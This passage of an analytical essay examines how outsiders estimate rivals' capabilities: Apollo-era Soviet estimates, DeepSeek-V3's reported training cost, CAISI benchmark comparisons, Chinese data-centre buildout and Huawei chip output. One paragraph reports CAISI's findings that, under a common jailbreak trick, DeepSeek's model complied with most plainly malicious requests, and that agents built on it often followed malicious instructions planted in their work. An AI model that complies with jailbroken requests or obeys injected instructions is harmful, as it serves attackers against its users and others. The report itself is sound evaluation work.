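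The dates are better evidence than the omissions in the sources. Low thought of the flight when the lunar module fell behind schedule, and proposed it when the Saturn V looked fit to fly. The Soviets had not yet sent a Zond around the Moon and back. Zond 5 did so in September, after Webb had agreed to the preparations but before Paine gave final approval, so it could have influenced only Paine's decision. TIME's *Space* reported that autumn that Webb was "mightily impressed" by it. But Webb had made approval depend on Apollo 7, and there is no sign that, without Zond 5, Paine would have refused after Apollo 7 succeeded. The Soviets were also less confident than NASA may have feared. In the National Archives' *Status of Soviet Preparations for Manned Lunar Spaceflight* (1969), intelligence officers reported that Soviet delegates at a congress in October 1968 gave the distinct impression that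 they could not yet send a man around the Moon without extreme risk.

The schedule is therefore the better explanation, and the Soviet threat was a reason not to waste time. A briefing on Zond may have made some managers more willing to agree.

### The photograph or the speech?

Hardly any of the public exaggeration came from misreading the mock-up. Webb made two of his three statements before any satellite had photographed it. He made the third afterwards, but its thrust figure cannot have come from the photograph. The analysts forecast the launch a few months too early, but Webb's phrase "shortly thereafter" was loose enough to cover that error.

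Most of the exaggeration came from what Webb chose to pass on. He gave the size of the rocket and roughly when it might fly, but left out the analysts' doubts about Soviet resources and their view that the landing was probably not meant to compete with Apollo. His remark about the Soviets being ahead for several years was his own, and he introduced it with "in my view". Some senators may have heard the analysts' doubts earlier, since Webb said he had given the subcommittee the same warning in 1966, possibly in a closed session.

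## DeepSeek: judging a programme from a model and its stated cost

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight language model called DeepSeek-V3 and put the cost of training it at about $5.6 million. A month later, many investors and commentators treated this as the price of catching up with American AI companies. Unlike Webb, DeepSeek printed the main qualification beside its figure, but many readers missed it.

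### What DeepSeek claimed

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) measures the work of training in chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. DeepSeek used the H800, which Nvidia had adapted from its H100 for sale in China under American export rules. In pre-training, the model learned from a vast body of text. DeepSeek's engineers then extended the length of text it could handle, and in post-training they taught it to answer questions well.

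| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the text length | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 per chip-hour is an assumed rental price. The engineers did not say DeepSeek had paid it, and they called the 2,048 chips "our cluster", which suggests the company was not renting them by the hour. The same run would have cost $2.8 million at $1 per chip-hour and $11.2 million at $4.

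They also wrote that the total covered only the "official training" of V3. It left out earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one part of a design to see what difference it makes. The total is chip-hours multiplied by a price, so it also excludes salaries and abandoned models. During post-training, the engineers used distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, to give V3 some of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 models, but the cost table has no line for developing R1.

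DeepSeek was therefore claiming only that someone who already had its design, code and data could repeat the run with about $5.6 million of rented computing. It did not say how much more it had spent finding that design.

### Checking the arithmetic

An outsider can check the narrow claim with a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, because it is a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. These 37 billion are the active parameters. Passing a token through the model takes about two operations for each of them, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust them afterwards takes about four more, which gives the six in the formula. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens,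 so:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The 2.788 million chip-hours come to about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. Dividing the estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by this figure gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip. The H800's top speed with 16-bit numbers is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴, so DeepSeek would have achieved about a third of it. That is believable, since Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip is about twice as fast, so it probably used less than a third of the speed available to it.

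The chip's top speed also sets a minimum number of chip-hours. Even a perfectly efficient run at 16-bit precision would have taken about 920,000, so DeepSeek would have needed to explain a claim of 500,000.

Carelessly using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would have made an honest claim look fraudulent, because the chips would seem to have run at six times their top speed.

Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists V3 at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and marks the estimate "confident". *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, roughly a tenth fewer than DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million, mainly because it assumes cheaper computing.

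All these checks depend partly on trusting DeepSeek's own figures. Anyone who downloads V3 can count its parameters, but not the tokens it was trained on. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and twice as many chip-hours, and halved both numbers in its report, the arithmetic would have come out the same. The check would catch false figures only if they were inconsistent with each other. There is no particular sign that DeepSeek adjusted its figures to match, as the reported amount of text is ordinary for a model of this size.

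V3 does seem to have been unusually cheap to train. DeepSeek compared it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six months earlier. Epoch AI lists Sonnet's training compute as 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eight times V3's. But it marks that figure "speculative" because Anthropic has not published the details that DeepSeek did, so the American side of the comparison is the less certain one.

### From one run to a whole company

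The sum that CIA analysts used in 1965 to price the Soviet programme from its launch site works here too:

programme cost = cost of final run ÷ final run's share of programme cost

DeepSeek's total spending on V3 was about $56 million if the final run accounted for 10 per cent of it, and about $560 million if the run accounted for 1 per cent. Outsiders had no good figure for this share, whereas the CIA at least had Apollo as an example, though a misleading one. Readers who took $5.6 million as the cost of the whole effort were in effect assuming that the share was 100 per cent.

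The training figures also don't show how many chips DeepSeek owned. DeepSeek needed 180,000 chip-hours for each trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on 2,048 chips, and pre-training took about 54 days. A company that owned only 2,048 H800s could have done this, and so could one that owned twenty times as many and used the rest for experiments or customers.

In January 2025 several people estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s and to be unable to discuss them because of American export controls. He offered no evidence, and his company sold training data to DeepSeek's American competitors. SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry, also estimated about 50,000 chips of the same generation. But it thought only about 10,000 were H100s, another 10,000 were H800s, and many of the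 rest were H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could then legally sell in China. It also thought DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that had founded it. SemiAnalysis did not publish enough detail for others to check the count.

Dario Amodei, the head of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, repeated the 50,000 figure that month as a report he could not confirm, in an essay supporting export controls. The three people who gave this number may all have got it from one source, so they may not be three independent estimates.

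DeepSeek had reasons to emphasise how little it had used, since a low figure advertised its engineers' skill and drew less attention to how it obtained its chips. But its report does not conflict with the larger estimates, because a company can train one model on 2,048 chips and own 50,000. SemiAnalysis's breakdown is the most useful of the three accounts because it separates chips that differ greatly in speed and legality, but it is an estimate that outsiders cannot verify.

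### January 2025

On 20 January 2025, almost a month after V3's cost became public, DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek's free app soon topped Apple's download chart in the United States. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent, cutting the company's value by nearly $600 billion. Many investors feared that if a good model cost $5.6 million to train, American companies had ordered far too many chips.

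This reasoning treated the cost of V3's final training run as the cost of the whole programme, and often as the cost of R1 too. It also assumed that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. Developers might instead spend the same money on larger models, or find more customers for cheaper ones.

President Donald Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that persuaded many Americans they had fallen behind. The comparison was apt in one respect, since Sputnik also showed a real ability from which people drew conclusions about a much larger programme.

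The US government was in a better position than the market because its staff could test how well R1 worked while the public argued about a cost figure. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that government testers examined R1 within a week of its release. The results went unpublished for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do with them.

DeepSeek's next major model, V4, caused much less alarm in the spring of 2026. Thorbecke writes in *DeepSeek's V4 Model Shows Widening Gap with US Frontier AI* that nobody declared a new Sputnik moment and that "global markets shrugged".

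### Testing the downloaded models

The government testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In September 2025, CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek. It compared R1, an updated R1 from May and the newer V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

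The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, but the margin varied widely. CAISI repeated some of the scores that December, when it evaluated a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI.

| Benchmark (percentage correct) | R1, January 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 16.7 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 25.4 | 54.8 | 63.0 |
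| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 72.6 | 79.3 | 86.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.8 |

Any estimate of the gap between the two countries depended on the skill tested, since V3.1 looked level on general knowledge but far behind on hacking. DeepSeek had also more than doubled its scores on hacking and software in seven months.

CAISI also found DeepSeek's models easier to misuse. When its staff used a common trick to get round the safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. CAISI's announcement includes no reply from DeepSeek.

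Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in the same announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That describes the hacking scores fairly but the science and knowledge scores poorly. Webb had made a rival sound stronger while asking Congress for money, whereas Lutnick made one sound weaker while warning people against relying on its products. Both had better evidence than most listeners and chose the part that suited their argument. Unlike Webb's secret sources, CAISI publishes its scores, so readers can compare them with Lutnick's summary.

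CAISI's next study of DeepSeek gives some reason to trust CAISI despite its place in government, because the result did not favour American companies. In September 2025 CAISI had reported that an American model cost 35 per cent less to use than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

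CAISI's main finding was that V4 Pro lagged about eight months behind the frontier, the strongest publicly released models at a given time. DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI's staff had reproduced DeepSeek's score on one science benchmark, so they had no reason to think the company had made its numbers up. Much of the disagreement came from each side's choice of tests. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and included two whose questions were not public, so DeepSeek could not easily have trained for them. On one of these, which involves rewriting software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. Both scored 96 per cent on a public mathematics contest.

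Leaked questions cannot explain the whole difference, because V4 Pro also did badly on a public set of hacking challenges. It seems to have been weaker at long practical tasks than at short questions with a single answer.

To turn such scores into one number, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, both estimated from all the results together:

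chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then rescales ability so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and V4 Pro had 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about twelve times higher. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed more than nine times in ten. The result depends on the mix of tests, and CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. With more mathematics and less hacking, V4 Pro would have scored closer to GPT-5.5.

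CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) again found that a developer's claims were more favourable than the test results. Z.ai, a Chinese company, had placed the coding ability of its open-weight model between two of Anthropic's newest models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's staff downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers. It scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private software test and was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

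The testers have also become faster. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a week later the British and American governments' institutes published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a web browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so about half the time.

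### When a model has learned from its rivals

These tests measure what a model can do, but they are weaker evidence of its maker's abilities, because the maker may have used a competitor's model to help develop it.

DeepSeek openly described distilling from its own R1. The dispute is over Chinese companies that distil from American models against the owners' wishes. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. In 2026, according to The Decoder, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere.

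A distilled model is as useful, and as dangerous if misused, as any other model with the same abilities. But its training cost leaves out what the American developer spent on the original. The Chinese developer could also find it hard to make its next model if it lost access to the American model. Two companies whose models score equally today might therefore progress at very different speeds.

Distillation is hard to detect from test scores. A White House memorandum of April 2026 argued that distilled models match the originals on selected benchmarks without reproducing their full performance. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weak hacking results support the accusation against Moonshot. The results are consistent with the accusation, but a company could also get them by training a somewhat weaker model entirely by itself, or by preparing its model for well-known tests.

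Evidence from inside the companies is more useful. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its planned date for a flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Z.ai had probably been relying on the output of American models.

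This evidence has limits too. It comes from an anonymous source, and Z.ai had not responded to the newspaper. A new American rule also took effect on 19 November, restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely. If both companies slow down in 2027, the effect of lost chips will be difficult to separate from that of lost output. Z.ai had not stopped entirely, since it released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week.

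### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates published in 2026 range from Chinese models being almost level with American ones to being eight months behind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says the gap between the top American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely", and Caixin Global (2026) gives the report's figure as 2.7 per cent. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record, although Caixin had reported a smaller one in April.

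Other groups measure the gap in time. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index and measures how long Chinese models took to reach a level American models had already reached. British government testers do something similar for hacking ability. The measurements below do not all compare the same things.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
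| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, by release date | about 6 months |
| British testers, reported by The Decoder | Open-weight and closed models | 4 to 7 months |

Estimates of a 3 per cent gap and a seven-month gap can both be correct. If every good model now passes many of the same tests, the average difference in score will be small, but the leader may still have taken half a year to gain those few points.

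Even the number of months a model lags depends on how the lag is measured. Suppose an American company releases a model that scores 100 in January and one that scores 120 in July, and a Chinese model scores 110 in October. The Chinese model is nine months behind the first and three months behind the second. scaling01 describes both methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's models and measure the gap between the lines. In this example, that gives a lag of about six months.

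CAISI's estimate of the gap fell from eight months to six between April and June, but a change of tests probably explains much of the apparent improvement. GLM-5.2 came out nearly two months after V4 Pro and scored almost the same on the tests of software, science and mathematics, so the gap should have grown. Between the two evaluations, CAISI dropped abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had scored 46 per cent to GPT-5.5's 79, and added a new hacking benchmark.

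For Chinese models as a whole, six to eight months is the best-supported range for the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's figure of four months for open-weight models does not directly contradict this, because it compares kinds of release rather than countries, and its index uses different tests. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months as the restrictions on chips and distillation took effect. That is a forecast, and a nine-month gap would still be within the range Epoch AI has recorded since 2023.

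## Data centres and chips: what a building shows

American restrictions hold Chinese companies back only if those companies are short of good chips. Outsiders cannot count the chips directly, but they can see the buildings meant to house the chips, and sometimes the paperwork for those buildings.

### The data centres in the Xinjiang desert

In July 2025 reporters found a large Chinese construction programme by reading investment approvals, tenders and company filings. According to Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips*, Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the western deserts. That was more than twice as many as outsiders thought DeepSeek had. The Decoder reports that the plans specified H100s or H200s, which the United States had restricted since 2022. 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000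 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that about 70 per cent of the chips, or 80,500, were planned for a single compound in Yiwu County, Xinjiang.

A company called Nyocor planned to install 625 servers holding about 5,000 H100s, starting with 250 servers. The reporters confirmed that there was a construction site on the outskirts of Yiwu.

The approvals showed that local officials had agreed to the projects, the tenders showed which servers the companies wanted, and the site showed that somebody was spending money on buildings. None of this showed that any chips had arrived. Nvidia could not legally sell the chips to these companies without an American licence, and Washington had granted none. The documents did not explain how the companies would get them. A developer may also name the best chip on the market even if it cannot get one, because this makes a project more attractive to officials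 and investors. Eight operators in Yiwu ignored or refused requests for interviews, or agreed and then cancelled.

American officials could not confirm that the chips were there either. TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* reports that Bloomberg spoke to more than a dozen people who had worked on US government investigations or knew about them. They had not known about the construction in Xinjiang. They believed that banned chips were reaching China, but knew of no smuggling network able to gather 100,000 of them and send them to one place. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, treated smuggling as a fact, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had denied that there was any evidence of it. According to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, Nvidia also argued that smuggled products were no basis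 for a large, efficient data centre. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, since proof of smuggling would have strengthened the case for tighter controls on its sales.

Bloomberg's reporters found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned chips or could do so, or that smaller numbers had gone to central sites. Some retellings were less careful than the report. Asia Business Daily headlined its summary *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, although the text questioned whether China could obtain the chips at all.

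The Yiwu project has since turned out to be real but slow. Chinese officials measure computing capacity in "P", meaning 10¹⁵ operations a second. Yu (2026) reported in *Xinjiang Daily* that companies in the Yiwu computing zone had 7,500 P in use at the end of January 2026 and were connecting another 14,500 P. The developers planned more than 60,000 P for the main building alone. An H100 reaches about 1 P with 16-bit numbers and 2 P with 8-bit numbers, but the Yiwu figures come without a stated precision. Nearly seven months after Bloomberg's report, Yiwu was using about 9 per cent of the capacity of 80,500 H100s, or about 5 per cent if officials were counting 8-bit operations.

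The state news agency Xinhua's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026) is consistent with these numbers. It describes a visit to a 200-square-metre room where hundreds of servers ran day and night. If each server held eight chips, as planned for Nyocor's servers, the room would have held a few thousand chips. A local official told Xinhua that three customers were competing for one company's capacity.

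The published figures count operations, so they do not show whether the chips came from Nvidia, Huawei or another company. Legally sold Nvidia chips were not the source at first. The United States decided in late 2025 to allow sales of the H200, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported in 2026 that none had shipped. Washington required Chinese buyers to use the chips only inside China, but Beijing had told its companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. Smuggling remains possible. At a 2026 congressional hearing, according to Legis1, lawmakers questioned Kessler about reports that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were reaching China through loopholes.

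### Built, filled and used

MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that many of China's new AI data centres were unused. It cited estimates in the Chinese press that up to 80 per cent of the newly built computing capacity was idle. If that was roughly right, anyone who counted buildings would have overestimated China's working capacity several times over.

*China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the American intelligence company Strider, cites a Chinese research institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres completed or announced by mid-2024. Strider added up the projects it could find and got more than 750,000 P of projected capacity, against a national target of 105,000 P for 2025. A total like this includes projects that exist only on paper. By June 2026 the city of Hohhot in Inner Mongolia alone was reporting more than 125,000 P, according to Lian (2026).

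Announced figures can be far larger than what has opened. In August 2026 a Chinese company opened the first part of a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. The headline of Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* (2026) gives the planned size, but the part that opened was 120 megawatts (MW), 6 per cent of the total. At Tuoli in Xinjiang, Yu reports, companies had registered 75,000 P and were running 12,500 P, and officials expected to have 30,000 P built by the end of 2026. These sites were unfinished. A finished data centre may also be partly idle, with racks that have no servers or servers that have no customers.

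Chinese AI companies were complaining of a shortage of computing power at the same time. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that they routinely acknowledge it. The complaints and the reports of idle centres can both be true. Training a large model takes thousands of similar chips with fast connections between them, so a company cannot easily make up for a shortage with older chips scattered among small centres. A remote site is also less suitable for serving customers who want quick answers.

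### How Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity

Epoch AI has the most fully documented public method for estimating what a data centre can do. Its researchers find sites through news, company announcements, social media and satellite images. In December 2026 they estimated that their database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range from 30 to 79 per cent.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse by the combination of cooling equipment outside or on the roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. In China the substation is often inside its own building. The researchers then look for permits. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application often gives their number and power. Generators sometimes cover only part of a site's electricity needs, so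 the researchers compare the permit with other evidence.

Their main estimate starts with heat. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment has to be about as powerful as the computers. The researchers collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity depends on the type of unit, the number and width of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. They count the units in a satellite picture and calculate:

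power for computing = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. To get the power of the whole site, they multiply the result by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others. They then estimate the number of chips:

number of chips = power for computing ÷ power per chip, including its share of the servers and network

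This step requires knowing which chips are inside. If no document identifies them, the researchers infer the type from their estimates of which companies own which chips, and assume that chips go into service one quarter after they are sold. For a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025, for example, they would assume Nvidia's B200. Finally, they multiply the number of chips by the speed of each.

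The cooling estimate has done well in some checks. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow through the towers, given in a permit, converts to about 212 MW. For Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that Oracle is building for OpenAI, six sources of evidence gave estimates between 139 and 190 MW per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

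Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the predicted figure. In practice the errors have been smaller. Where Epoch AI had another value to compare with, its model's estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of that value. The researchers expect four out of five estimates of computing power, in megawatts, to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But the errors were larger before they adjusted the model, and they did so after comparing it with these same reference values, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a test on new sites would be.

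The method can also fail badly when the analyst misidentifies the equipment. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have the opposite problem, as they can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious fans outside.

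### A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia

Estimates for Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in China, depend heavily on visible signs at the site. Huawei has been building the campus since October 2023, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows it building by building. The researchers judged that the first building was running in June 2025 because its fans had left coloured smears in a satellite picture. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each colour. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above the same building but none above the next one, where a crane was still at work. By May the next building's fans were turning too, and cars were parked outside.

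By August 2026 three buildings were running. Epoch AI estimated that they had 170 MW of power for computing and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Its *AI data centers* puts this at 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world.

Satellites could not show how many of Huawei's racks held servers, so the researchers assumed 76 per cent, the reported figure for the development zone around the campus. If Huawei's true figure were 50 per cent, the estimate would fall from 81,000 to about 53,000. At another Inner Mongolian site, run by the data-centre company VNET, even the customer is uncertain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes the chips there as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok.

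Specialists have disagreed about how useful satellite images are. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that cameras cannot see chips through a roof, but defends the images as an independent check on construction and a basis for broad estimates of capacity. It compares images of a site in the United Arab Emirates and of xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis with company announcements, and finds inconsistencies at both. Epoch AI's results support the federation on power, but Heim and Pilz are still mostly right about the chips, because Epoch AI has to get their type and number from other evidence.

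Thermal pictures can help show whether a data centre is in use. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the company's satellite can detect when a new site starts working, sometimes weeks before any announcement. *Space.com* published one of SatVu's pictures in *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. The article reports SatVu's claim that the picture showed which cooling units and substations were under load. SatVu sells these pictures, so its claims need testing, but the principle is sound because a hall full of working chips must give off heat that an empty hall does not.

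### The same building, a ninth of the computing

An invented example shows how far the contents of a building can change the answer. Suppose an analyst correctly estimates that a site can draw 100 MW. Dividing by 1.2 leaves about 83 MW for computing. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, the site has room for:

83,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 60,000 chips

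Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the owner uses all of them to train one model for 90 days at 35 per cent of their top speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so:

60,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is nearly fifty times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. If the owner has filled only a third of the halls, and export controls have forced it to use chips that are a third as fast but need as much power, the training compute falls ninefold. It would then be about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly five times that of DeepSeek-V3, though the walls, substation and cooling units could look the same.

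Epoch AI's typical error of 1.4 applies to its power estimates and does not cover mistakes like these. The CIA's analysts had a similar problem in 1965, when they measured Complex J fairly well and then multiplied its cost by an assumed ratio. A thermal image might reveal the empty halls in this example, but not the slower chips. To identify the chips, an analyst would need to know what the owner had bought, and in China that increasingly means knowing what Huawei can make.

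### How many AI chips does Huawei make?

In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei would be able to make only 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Private analysts' estimates for 2025 were about four times as high. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives 805,000, up from 507,000 in 2024, and Epoch AI gives 800,000.

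The estimates for 2026 vary even more. In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to the commerce secretary about the decision to allow H200 sales, quoting a news report that officials had taken into account an estimate of "a few million" of one Ascend model, the 910C, for 2026. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascend chips of all models, which matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei expected to ship. Feith cited a much smaller number from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

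| Estimate | Year | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | Ascend production capacity |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 805,000 | Ascend chips |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Ascend chips |
| Estimate quoted by the House Select Committee on China | 2026 | "a few million" | 910C production capacity |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Ascend chips, equal to 880,000 H100s |
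| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | 2026 | 62,000 to 160,000 | Equivalents of Nvidia's B300 |

Foreign parts probably explain much of the disagreement about 2025. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes Kessler as saying that "production capacity" would be "at or below 200,000". That could refer only to chips made entirely in Chinese factories. But an examination of a 910C found that the Taiwanese company TSMC had made its processors and that its memory came from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large quantities of both during 2024 and 2025. An analyst who counted only Chinese capacity would have missed every chip that Huawei assembled from this stock.

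Memory matters as much as processors. The fastest AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, layers of memory stacked beside the processor, and Chinese companies make little of it. Epoch AI based its 2026 estimate on how many chips each source of memory could support. It got 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory, 430,000 from foreign stockpiles and memory smuggled in 2025, 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 80,000 with further smuggled memory. Chinese high-bandwidth memory accounts for only about a sixth of the total.

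The estimates are also hard to compare because they use different units. Nvidia's B300 can do 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations a second as Huawei's Ascend 950. If all 1.5 million chips were Ascend 950s, they would equal about 220,000 B300s by that measure. The Institute for Progress's top figure of 160,000 is not far below this, although it looks almost ten times smaller than 1.5 million. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress puts it at 1 to 2 per cent of American production, which includes other companies' chips. Both figures probably overstate Huawei's relative computing power, because its software uses the hardware less efficiently.

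Huawei's revenue gives another rough check on the estimate of 1.5 million chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, which would average $8,000 per chip. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the better version of the Ascend 950. If Huawei sold 320,000 of those at that price, the other 1.18 million chips would have to bring in less than $5,000 each. Perhaps the older and slower chips are that cheap, or the estimate is too high. Huawei also puts chips in its own data centres, as at Horinger, and those would not count as sales.

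The American government used a low estimate and a high one within about six months, and each suited its policy at the time. In June 2025 Kessler was answering lawmakers who worried that China was catching up, and his low estimate supported the view that export controls were working, though he also warned against complacency. In December the estimate of "a few million" supported selling H200s, since there is less reason to withhold a chip from a country that can make its own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argued instead that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029.

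Epoch AI's 1.5 million is the best of these estimates for 2026 because its researchers show how they reached it, so readers can change any assumption they doubt. The researchers say the exact mix of chips is uncertain. Even at the high end of their range, Huawei would make only 6 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia.

### Could a country hide a large data centre?

American investigators had not noticed the construction in Xinjiang, even though the developers had published tenders. A government that wanted to hide a site would be more careful. Researchers have begun to study how well a government could hide one, mainly because a treaty limiting AI would depend on finding undeclared sites.

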